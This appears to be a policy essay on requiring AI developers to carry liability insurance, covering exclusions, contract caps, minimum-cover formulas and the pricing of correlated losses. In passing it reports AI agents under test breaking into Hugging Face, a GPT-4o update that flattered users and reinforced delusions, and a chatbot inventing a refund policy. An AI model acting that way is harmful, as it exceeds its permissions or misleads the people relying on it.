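A few insurers sell "affirmative" cover, which explicitly includes harm caused by AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Armilla, a start-up, raised its limit to $25m in January 2026, and that Testudo, a British start-up linked to the Lloyd's of London market, began underwriting the same month. AIUC also has backing from Lloyd's. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25m to $50m per customer.

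Brokers often build a large program by stacking policies from different insurers. A developer would need 600 policies of $50m each to reach the $30bn in the table.

The products are also aimed mostly at companies that use AI. Cowbell, a US insurer, plans to sell a standalone AI liability policy to small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents from January 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes the policy as covering claims for injury and property damage as well as the customer's own losses. It could compensate some victims of a developer's model, but the deployer would pay the premium.

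Large developers buy specialist policies, and the Wall Street Journal article explains why they might want one that covers only a small part of their exposure. The insurer often tests the model before accepting the risk, so the policy reassures investors and regulators that someone outside the company has examined it. That information is useful, but an insurer with a $50m limit loses little if its assessment is wrong.

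Policy terms can also limit cover. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer, so the black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover a developer wants. The declared-purpose condition is almost as unhelpful to a developer whose customers use its model for anything from tax advice to controlling machinery. Some insurers avoid the risk completely. The head of European cyber insurance at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, called large language models "too much of a black box", Futurism reports.

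Much of the evidence in this field comes from these sellers, who benefit if customers believe that the danger is large and that their existing insurance will not pay. AIUC produced the $100bn estimate, and Testudo compiled the widely quoted finding that lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The sellers are more credible about the limits they cannot offer. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He would have good reason to advertise such cover if he could arrange it.

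### Silent cover and the forms that remove it

Most of the insurance that now applies to AI does not mention it. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The shop has commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy US businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage. The policy covers bodily injury and has no exception for chatbots, so the insurer would probably have to pay. This is called "silent" cover, and Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry. Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far.

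Silent cover compensates victims but does little to improve safety. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risk, so a company pays the same premium whether or not it has tested its chatbot. Lockton Re wrote the study with Armilla, which sells explicit AI cover and so has an interest in this conclusion, but insurers' attempts to limit silent cover suggest that they agree with it.

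Those attempts rely largely on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). ISO belongs to the data company Verisk and drafts policy forms for much of the US industry. It published generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to general liability policies from January 2026. Insurance Journal gives Verisk's description of three forms.

| Form | Claims it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
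|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 removes only one kind of claim for a business that uses AI occasionally, but it leaves a developer, whose whole business is generative AI, with cover for little more than accidents on its premises, such as a visitor tripping. It also removes cover for the deaths, injuries and property damage included in the draft duty, so a mandate would have to forbid these exclusions in any policy that a developer uses to comply.

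*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted the filings and found 4,078 state-level records up to July 31, 2026. They covered 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 were in force. Filings peaked in February, at 413 for the month. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI damages, according to an April 2026 report in The Information that CSIS cites. CSIS also says that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year.

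These numbers mostly reflect where insurers may attach the exclusions to policies, rather than how often they do. Each record is for one state, so a single national insurer can account for dozens of them. The count therefore does not establish the headline claim of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. AIG filed for the exclusions but said it had no plans to use them, and Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited in November 2026. Insurers who fear losing customers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

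The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of corporate insurance and found cover excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations. This widely quoted figure also needs careful reading, because a company normally insures each risk under only one or two lines, so few of the combinations would ever provide cover. For example, a policy against employee theft would not cover an injury claim. The more useful finding is that some AI risks had no cover under any line.

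Where insurers do use exclusions, the wording can be broad. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI can apply even if a contractor used AI for only one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for executives' liability and professional errors that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. According to EconoFact, an insurer may struggle to prove that AI played a part in, for example, a cyberattack. Under Berkley's wording, an allegation would be enough. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

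In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and cause more disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. He argues that AI is becoming part of so many ordinary activities that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. According to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, added that there had been very few claims so far. Brokers act for insurance buyers, so Marsh has an interest in keeping cover broad.

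Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, replies that insurers that can't exclude AI losses might refuse a customer altogether. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) accepts that exclusions correct prices that ignored AI, but warns that an insurer stops learning about a risk once it has excluded it. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy the excluded cover back separately. Explicit cover at a separate price would be better for developers than policies that don't mention AI, but only if somebody sells it. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability cover, businesses could already buy standalone cyber policies. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" insurer (one licensed by the state to use approved forms) sells an equivalent for generative AI.

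### How developers' contracts pass the loss to deployers

Developers also limit what they owe their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at the fees the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that led to the claim, and CSIS reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers. The main exception is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringed someone's intellectual property rights, but not against claims for death, injury, discrimination or fraud.

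The cap limits what the customer can recover under the contract, but people injured by the model can still sue the developer directly. They may sue the deployer instead, because it is closer to them and its mistakes may be easier to prove. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $2m a year for a model, and patients injured by the model's advice win $60m from the hospital. If the cap is one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $2m from the developer. If the hospital's own insurer has added an AI exclusion, the hospital has to pay the other $58m itself, and patients may not receive everything they won.

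The cap also limits what the mandatory insurance would pay. If the same fault occurred at 100 such hospitals, patients would win $6bn, but the developer would owe the hospitals no more than $200m. Under the draft, the developer would bear the first $100m and its insurer at most the other $100m. The insurer would set its premium for that small loss, and the developer would have little reason to prevent the large one. A statute could avoid this by making contractual caps unenforceable when a deployer seeks reimbursement for injuries to the public, or by directing injured people's claims to the developer from the start, as Trout proposes for catastrophes.

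CSIS reports that even large deployers routinely accept conditions they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. Small businesses have less bargaining power and often no specialist staff to assess the risk. A December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the same pattern in the United Kingdom, where standard contracts shift liability away from large model developers.

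Developers do not always win these negotiations. Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed "uncapped indemnities", promises to reimburse another party's losses without limit. These increase Anthropic's exposure, and a liability policy may not cover them, because insurers often exclude obligations that a company accepted only by contract. CSIS partly defends developers' usual caps, arguing that a company that cannot price its own risk can hardly be expected to assume its customers' risk as well. The same argument applies even more strongly to a hospital that cannot inspect the model.

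### Whether the shortage will last

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about the insurability of AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies that are silent on AI already cover AI liability, and that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from tiny beginnings to a business worth $16.6bn in the United States alone. They also argue that courts should consider AI liability in separate categories, because a problem insuring one kind of harm does not mean that insurers cannot cover the others.

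The argument about categories is useful for designing an insurance requirement. Uncertainty over copyright, for example, is no reason to assume that injuries are uninsurable, and if the duty is limited to injury and property damage, insurers would be covering harm they have decades of experience with. Abraham and Sharkey's forecast is also plausible for most businesses. A shop or an accountancy firm may need a few million dollars of cover for a chatbot's mistakes, and specialist insurers already sell more than that.

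Their case is much weaker for the developers of the largest models. The new exclusions would remove silent cover, and developers' policies are the most likely to lose it. The $16.6bn market serves thousands of businesses, so its size is a poor guide to how much cover one company could buy. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. If capacity for a single developer doubled every three years from $300m, it would take about 20 years to reach $30bn.

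Capacity could grow faster. Lewin-Smith's claim that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover suggests that demand already exists, and Anthropic, with $131bn to lose, has more reason to buy insurance than a company with few assets. Studer told the Wall Street Journal that there was "too little capacity in every aspect" of AI risk, but that this was changing. Neither man has said how quickly insurers could supply that much cover, and both would earn money from selling it.

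## Setting the minimum amount of cover

A minimum near the $300m of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025 would barely affect safety. But the precaution in the earlier example breaks even at $30bn of cover, which is more than any insurer sells. Legislatures have used different methods to set minimums for cars, ships, reactors and rockets.

### How existing laws set the amount

| Activity | How the law sets the sum | Minimum cover for harm to others |
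|---|---|---|
| Driving in California | Flat sum | $30,000 per injured person, $60,000 per accident, and $15,000 for property |
| Driving in the EU | Flat sum | €6.45m per accident for injuries (or €1.3m per injured person) and €1.3m for property |
| Ordinary freight by truck between US states | Flat sum | $750,000 |
| Carrying oil by tanker | Rises with the size of the ship | About $6m to $126m |
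| Running a large US nuclear reactor | The most that private insurers sell on reasonable terms | $500m per site |
| Launching a rocket under a US license | Estimated loss from a severe accident | Varies by launch, up to $500m |

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first US state to require drivers to carry insurance, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A flat minimum suits driving because most cars can do roughly the same damage, but legislators forget to raise it. The $750,000 minimum for trucks has lost about two-thirds of its value to inflation since it was set in the 1980s. A bigger problem with a flat minimum for AI developers is that the developer of a model with a billion users would need no more cover than the developer of a model with ten thousand.

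The tanker rules come from the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which covers ships that carry more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy oil. Its amounts are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. A ship of up to 5,000 gross tons needs 4.51m SDR of cover. A larger ship of tonnage *T* needs 4.51m + 631 × (*T* − 5,000) SDR, up to a maximum of 89.77m. A tanker of 100,000 tons therefore needs about 64.5m SDR, or $90m.

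Two international funds, financed by a levy on companies that receive oil by sea, pay victims of oil spills when the shipowner's cover runs out. The main fund raises the total available for one spill to 203m SDR ($284m), and a supplementary fund, which fewer countries have joined, raises it to 750m SDR (about $1.05bn). Governments agreed to create the supplementary fund in 2003, after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain and the existing fund could at first pay claimants only 15 percent of their assessed losses.

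Tanker owners can buy far more cover than the treaty requires. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's fleet normally provide $1bn for oil pollution, so the requirement does not stop well-run ships from sailing. A similar rule for AI could require a modest amount from each developer and collect the rest from large deployers, who benefit from the models much as refiners benefit from the oil. Tonnage is a good measure of how much oil a ship can spill, but nobody has found an equally good measure of how much harm a language model can cause.

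The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 avoided the need for a measure by making reactor operators buy the largest amount of cover that private insurers would sell. In an essay comparing reactors with advanced AI, Reddy treats this requirement as the first of three mechanisms by which the law repaired operators' incentives. The amount was $60m in 1957 and has been $500m since 2024. Adjusted for inflation, $60m in 1957 is worth nearly $700m today, so the required cover has fallen in real terms. This is partly because operators have shared larger losses among themselves since the 1970s, but the record gives little reason to expect the rule to make an insurance market grow.

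Some minimums are too low. US law requires the operator of an offshore oil facility to prove that it can pay for a spill, but only up to $150m. BP was able to pay the more than $60bn that the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 cost it, but a small driller could not have.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss" of each rocket launch, meaning the worst damage to the public that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The launch company must insure that amount or show that it can pay it. The law caps the sum at $500m, or at the most cover available on the world market at reasonable cost if that is less. This is the closest existing match to what an AI scheme needs. However, the FAA can calculate where debris would fall and how many people live there, while no comparable calculation exists for a model that anyone can use for almost any task.

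### Proposals for AI developers

No legislature is known to have required developers of large language models by law to carry liability insurance. The closest existing rules apply to self-driving vehicles. California, for instance, requires a company testing self-driving cars on public streets to have $5m of cover through insurance, a bond or proof that it can insure itself.

The European Parliament came closest to a general rule in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of "high-risk" AI systems. "Operators" included businesses that ran the systems and companies that controlled them from behind the scenes, which could have covered some developers. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2m for death or injury and €1m for property damage or serious non-physical harm that caused financial loss. Each cap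 would have applied to the total paid to everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If one fault had cost ten injured people €1m each, they would have received €200,000 each.

The resolution did not bind the Commission, whose proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left compulsory insurance for a later review. The resolution's fixed sums would have suited a faulty surgical robot better than a language model with millions of users.

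In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, wanted governments to force AI companies to buy "nuclear-style insurance". When Bengio (2025) shared the article, he said more mildly that liability insurance for developers might be an "excellent market-based incentive" and was worth considering. He named no amount. Applied literally to AI today, the reactor rule would require developers to buy only as much cover as insurers now sell, which is a few hundred million dollars at most for the best-insured developer.

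Trout (2024) proposed a government insurance program that would be mandatory for developers of models trained above a threshold. Weil proposes that the US government set minimum cover for "different circumstances" and leave insurers to judge the models. He gives no amounts either, and says that linking insurance to the FRONTIER Act would require an amendment.

Most bills of 2025 and 2026 deal with liability or safety testing and leave out insurance:

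- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as events that kill 100 people or destroy property worth more than $1bn. It contains no duty to insure, so a developer with $300m of cover could owe more than three times that sum from the first case the bill applies to.
- According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.
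- A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they had reason to know of the danger and failed to take reasonable safeguards, reports MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.
- California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. It limits penalties to $1m, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out.

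In October 2026, Anthropic began circulating a draft federal law that would require testing, outside evaluation and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* does not mention insurance among the draft's requirements. The draft would also override certain state laws, so a state that wanted to require insurance would need to know whether its rule would survive. The political odds of an insurance requirement look poor for now, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while laws that match existing industry practice have passed.

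### Making cover rise with the size of the danger

A scheme that covers both start-ups and large companies needs a basis for scaling the minimum cover. Three hypothetical developers illustrate the problem. A large one earns $65bn a year by selling access to its models. A small one earns $200m from a companionship chatbot. An open-weight developer earns $2m from support contracts and publishes a model that, like the large developer's best model, can give real help with a serious cyberattack.

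The table sets the rate for each basis so that the large developer needs $10bn of cover, which means any difference between the rows comes from the choice of basis. The operation counts, user numbers and loss estimates are assumptions.

| Basis | Large developer | Chatbot developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $65bn, so $10bn of cover | $200m, so $31m | $2m, so $0.3m |
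| Weekly users of its own service | 1bn, so $10bn | 20m, so $200m | 1m, so $10m |
| Training compute (operations) | 2 × 10^27, so $10bn | 2 × 10^25, so $100m | 5 × 10^26, so $2.5bn |
| Measured capability | Top level, so $10bn | Lowest level, so $100m | Top level, so $10bn |
| Assessed maximum loss | $50bn, so $10bn | $1bn, so $200m | $60bn, so $12bn |

The open-weight developer needs the least cover if the minimum is based on revenue or users, the second most if it is based on compute, the joint most on capability, and the most on assessed loss. Its assessed loss is high because nobody can withdraw copies of its model or monitor how people use them. The chatbot developer needs six times as much cover if the minimum is based on users instead of revenue, because a companionship app earns little from each user but can harm many users.

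Revenue is the easiest basis to verify, because auditors already check it, and it tracks ability to pay. But it is a poor measure of the danger, and a company that builds a model into a search engine or an office suite can attribute most of the income to the older product. The law would need a rule for dividing that income, and developers would argue over it every year.

The number of users or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) is a better guide to everyday harm, such as bad medical advice. Tokens are the safer count because a person who runs a thousand agents is only one user, but a model that reasons at length uses many more tokens without becoming more dangerous. The counts come from the developer's own logs and would have to include customers who reach the model through cloud companies. A more serious problem is that neither measure covers unreleased models.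 The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so they would have added nothing to a requirement based on customers or sales.

Training compute can be measured even for unreleased models, and a regulator can verify it from chip records and power bills. Current thresholds range from 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act to 10^26 in the Future of Life Institute's bill, which adds a capability test. Compute tracks capability only loosely, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and obtain much of its ability with a fraction of the operations. The count should therefore include the operations used to train the large model.

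Some laws set their threshold in money instead of operations. An Illinois bill defines a frontier model by more than $100m of training compute, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If the price of an operation falls by 30 percent a year, $100m buys about six times as many operations after five years, so more powerful models escape the rule without any change in the law. A spending threshold also gives companies a reason to shift costs between years or subsidiaries. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses both kinds of shifting by counting development spending however the company books it and by defining when one firm controls another.

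Measured capability is the basis for the minimum that comes closest to what the public fears. But tests can miss an ability that a better prompt would reveal, and a developer whose model scores just below the next level has a strong incentive to stop looking, particularly if reaching that level would add $9bn to the required cover. Weil argues that the government would need no expertise on AI, since it would only set the minimum and check that insurers are solvent. That holds if the minimum depends on revenue or compute, but if it depends on capability, somebody in government has to decide which abilities are dangerous and whose tests count.

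An assessed maximum loss combines all of these considerations in one estimate, as the FAA's figure does for a launch, but it's also the easiest figure to dispute. For the chatbot developer, one assessor might suppose that a bad update contributes to 200 deaths at $5m each, a total of $1bn, while another might suppose 20 deaths, a total of $100m. No record of past accidents would show which estimate is right, and a developer that hires the assessor will get a low one.

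A sensible compromise would use training compute to decide which developers must report to the regulator, and an assessed loss to set each one's minimum cover. Few companies train models above 10^26 operations, so a regulator could examine them individually, using the same published scenarios for each. Smaller developers could use a formula based on tokens. A developer should never be able to lower its requirement by moving the model to a subsidiary. The Future of Life Institute's bill already treats companies under common management of model development as one developer.

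The statute should also prevent legal costs from counting toward the minimum, since they can use up money meant for victims. If the limit applies to the total of a year's claims, one accident in January can leave the public without cover for the rest of the year, so the statute should require the developer to restore its cover after a large claim.

A published minimum also shows claimants how much money is available. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* cites research finding that courts dismissed more lawsuits against company directors once companies had to disclose their premiums, which suggests that visible insurance attracts weak claims. The memo acknowledges that this visibility also helps people with good claims find a defendant who can pay.

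### When insurers will not sell the required amount

Every sum above $300m in the table exceeds OpenAI's reported cover. If the law required $10bn tomorrow, developers could not comply, and the government would have to exempt them or stop them from operating.

CSIS shows how quickly missing cover can stop an industry. On March 5, 2026, during the war with Iran, insurers withdrew cover for war risks in the Strait of Hormuz, and shipowners judged the voyage too expensive. Iran's missiles and mines would have deterred many of them anyway, so the episode makes insurers look more powerful than they are. When cover is missing, governments are more likely to excuse an industry they want to encourage than to let it stop. France made liability insurance compulsory for doctors and hospitals in March 2002. Several insurers left the market, and that December parliament moved the cost of the worst hospital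 infections to a public fund.

Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, "that is the system working". This is right if insurers cover its rivals and refuse only that developer, because the refusal then reflects its conduct. The argument is much weaker if insurers refuse everyone, because careful and reckless developers would both have to close and the price would not distinguish between them. A regulator should therefore check whether comparable developers have found cover before it treats a refusal as evidence of bad conduct. US states already require something similar of brokers, who must often collect three written refusals from licensed insurers before they may place a policy with an unlicensed one.

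The reactor and rocket laws lower the minimum to what the market sells at reasonable cost, so that the requirement does not become a ban when developers cannot buy enough cover. On its own, this limit would leave developers with too little cover to influence their behavior. It also lets insurers and their customers determine the legal minimum by how much cover they choose to buy and sell. A better design keeps the assessed sum as the target and fills the gap between it and the available cover by other means.

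The law could phase in the minimum, requiring $250m in the first year and doubling the sum annually to reach $32bn in the eighth. Insurers would know that demand was coming and could raise capital in advance. The schedule might prove too fast, so the regulator should be able to delay an increase by a year after publishing its reasons. California is raising its minimum cover for drivers more slowly, with one increase in 2025 and another already fixed for 2035.

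**Other proof of funds.** Developers could cover the rest with a trust, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a parent company's guarantee. If the developer in the earlier example, with assets of $10bn, moves $5bn into a trust for victims, its other creditors cannot claim that money. But the trust, like a captive, adds nothing to what the developer can lose, so the $200m precaution still saves it only $50m a year. If a parent with $500bn of assets guarantees the developer's debts, the two companies together can lose the whole $100bn, and the precaution saves them $500m a year.

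A trust is also an expensive substitute for insurance. If the $5bn earns 4 percent in government bonds and would have earned 12 percent in the business, the trust costs $400m a year. An insurer facing the same 1 percent chance of paying out the full $5bn would pay $50m a year on average. It would charge more than that, but unlike the developer, it can use the same capital to cover hurricanes and plane crashes.

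These devices all pay victims after the harm has occurred. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds cannot compensate for an existential harm, and calls for licensing and testing before release instead. The objection is sound for harms of that size, but it gives no reason to leave smaller catastrophes uninsured.

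Residual insurance schemes help people whom insurers have refused. Many US states make motor insurers share the drivers whom no company wants. In France, a person who must insure and has been refused can go to a public bureau, which sets a premium at which the insurer has to accept. These schemes do not increase the losses that insurers can bear. Forcing ten insurers to accept a developer does not help if together they can afford to lose only $300m.

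A residual insurer for AI would therefore need capital of its own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual owned by the developers, and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes public backing modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Whoever owns the residual insurer, it should charge more than private insurers do, because if it charged less, developers would leave the private market, starting with the riskiest.

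### Small firms and open-weight developers

A flat minimum is hardest on small companies. Suppose every developer had to hold $1bn of cover at a premium of 2 percent, or $20m a year. The large developer would pay 0.03 percent of its revenue, the chatbot developer 10 percent, and the open-weight developer ten times its revenue. Even if the minimum rose with company size, small developers would still pay proportionally more, because an insurer has to examine a small developer's model almost as thoroughly as a large developer's. Insurers may skip the examination, and the memo on negative effects warns that careful firms would then subsidize careless ones.

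The draft duty also creates a problem for small firms. It covers only losses above $100m, on the assumption that the developer can pay the first $100m. If the chatbot developer has $60m in assets and owes $150m to 50 injured users, it pays $60m and goes bankrupt. Its insurer pays the $50m above the threshold, and the victims are $40m short even though the policy has not reached its limit. The threshold should therefore be lower for developers with fewer assets, perhaps a tenth of those assets. In this example, the threshold would be $6m, the insurer would pay $144m and the victims would receive the full $150m. The policy should also pay from the first dollar if the developer is insolvent.

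That protection makes the small developer's policy more expensive, because small losses are more common than large ones. Trade associations could buy cover for a group of small developers, which would spread the cost of the insurer's inspections. Legislators will also face pressure to exempt small firms. If the scheme is for catastrophes, an exemption for models below the compute threshold is easy to defend, but an exemption based on revenue is not easy to defend, because it would also exempt the open-weight developer, whose model is as capable as the large developer's.

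The Future of Life Institute's bill would make that developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Liability policies often pay only for claims made while they are in force, so if the developer closed after a year, the remaining four years would be uninsured. The law could require it to buy all five years of cover at release. With the $2.5bn of cover that the compute formula requires and a premium of 1 percent a year, this would cost $125m, more than sixty years of its income.

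The developer could keep the model behind its own service, find a sponsor to pay the premium, or train a model without the dangerous ability. If it can do none of these, the insurance duty will prevent the release. In that case the duty is in effect a ban, as some supporters of open models would say. Whether the ban is justified depends on whether the assessed loss is roughly accurate.

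## Pricing a risk with little loss history and correlated losses

The insurer in the earlier examples charged only what it expected to pay out, which was $500m a year for $50bn of cover against an accident with a 1 percent yearly chance. A real insurer must charge more, because it also has to pay its staff and keep money ready for the year when the accident happens. These extra costs can be several times the expected loss. They depend on how much the insurer's yearly claims could vary, which is hard to estimate for language models because few claims have reached insurers and one fault can injure many people at once.

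### From expected loss to premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the yearly frequency of claims multiplied by their average size, or severity. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals, shops and law firms that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $10m claim. On average ten will claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $100m, or $100,000 per firm.

The premium must also pay for expenses, such as brokers' commissions, salaries and the cost of investigating claims. We assume that these take 25 percent of the premium.

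Finally, the insurer needs capital, its owners' money, to pay claims in a year that turns out worse than expected. Investors who provide this capital may lose it, so they want more than government bonds pay. If they want an extra 10 percent a year, each $100m of capital adds $10m to the yearly cost of the cover. With *E* for the expected loss, *C* for the capital, *k* for its yearly cost and *e* for the share of the premium that goes on expenses, the formula is:

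*premium = (E + kC) / (1 − e)*

The amount of capital depends on how far a year's claims are likely to stray from the average. The usual measure is the standard deviation. For one firm in the example, it is $10m × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $1m. If the firms' losses are independent, the standard deviation for all 1,000 is √1,000 times as large, or about $31m. The standard deviation grows much more slowly than the number of firms because one firm's bad year usually coincides with others' good years.

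Losses at firms that use the same model are correlated. Correlation ranges from 0 for unrelated losses to 1 for losses that always coincide. With *n* firms, a standard deviation of *s* for each and a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the total loss has a standard deviation of *s* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). Among 1,000 firms, a correlation of 0.1 makes this standard deviation about ten times as large as it would be if the losses were uncorrelated. The table is based on a rule of thumb that the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations.

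| 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $10m loss | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100m | $100m |
| Standard deviation | $31m | $316m |
| Capital of three standard deviations | $94m | $948m |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $9m | $95m |
| Premium before expenses | $109m | $195m |
| Premium including expenses | $146m | $260m |

Selling more policies solves the problem only when losses are independent, as in the first column. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 insured firms then cuts the cost of capital from about $9,400 to $3,000 per firm. With a correlation of 0.1, it stays at about $94,000 per firm, because the larger insurer has ten times as many customers exposed to the same fault.

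Requiring developers to insure creates a different difficulty, because there are so few of them. If the insurer covers ten developers for $1bn each, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of losing the whole amount, the expected loss is again $100m. The standard deviation is $315m, almost the same as for the 1,000 correlated firms. Developers' cover would therefore need a lot of capital even if their losses were independent.

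### Why a bell curve understates the worst years

If yearly losses followed a bell curve, they would exceed the average by more than three standard deviations only about once in 740 years, so the insurer of the 1,000 correlated firms, with $100m for expected claims and $948m of capital, would look very safe. But very different patterns of loss can have the same standard deviation, which measures only the typical spread.

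Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 each firm has a 0.68 percent chance of a claim. In the other year, a fault in a model that many of the firms use raises the chance to 32 percent. The expected loss is still $100m, the correlation 0.1 and the standard deviation $316m. An ordinary year costs about $68m, but a year with the shared fault costs $3.2bn, three times what the insurer has. The insurer would fail about once a century, more than seven times as often as the bell curve implies.

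Insurers also measure such risks by value at risk, the loss that only a given share of years exceeds. In this example, losses are $120m or less in about 95 percent of years, so the 95 percent value at risk is $120m, and it would be the same if the shared fault cost $30bn. Tail value at risk is the average loss in the worst years, so it does reflect the size of the disaster. It is about $750m for the worst 5 percent of years and $3.2bn for the worst 1 percent. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital for all but one year in 200, an amount that would reflect this fault but might not reflect one that happened every 300 years. Swiss rules use the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years.

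If the insurer holds enough capital to pay the $3.2bn, the capital costs about $313m a year and the premium before expenses rises from $195m to $413m. Each firm would then pay about $550,000 a year, including expenses, for $10m of cover against a 1 percent risk, and most would rather go without insurance at that price.

Individual losses can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing more than $100m of harm, and every tenfold increase in size makes the accident ten times rarer. An insurer covering the layer of harm between $100m and $1bn would expect to pay about $2.3m a year, as would insurers covering the layers from $1bn to $10bn and from $10bn to $100bn. The total expected loss keeps growing as long as larger accidents are possible, so an insurer can price cover with a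 fixed limit but not unlimited cover.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper led by Trout with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, warns that AI losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the worst cases. Each added policy would then increase the insurer's exposure to a catastrophe faster than its premium income. The paper's evidence is the rising size of the largest disputes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over AI search results that it said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few lawsuits can't establish the shape of the loss distribution, but they suggest that early claims are a poor guide to the size of later ones.

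### One fault, many claims

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is a good recent case of correlated loss, though it did not involve AI. The security company sent customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the failure disrupted about a quarter of the 500 largest US companies, not far below the 32 percent in the example. It put their direct losses, excluding Microsoft's, at $5.4bn. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the United States as a whole.

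Parametrix estimated that insurance would pay only 10 to 20 percent of the large companies' losses, because cyber policies had low limits and many did not start paying until an outage had lasted several hours. The insurance industry coped with the outage partly because its policies covered so little of the loss. Most of the loss was business income, which the draft duty for AI developers excludes, so the outage does not show how large the injury claims from a faulty model would be. It is still good evidence that one supplier's mistake can affect thousands of firms at once.

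AI suppliers are at least as concentrated. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses deploy, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users complained that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Everyone who used the model that week encountered the same behavior. The paper notes that businesses often keep a second supplier's model ready and that developers can correct faults quickly. These measures shorten outages but do not help people the faulty version has already harmed.

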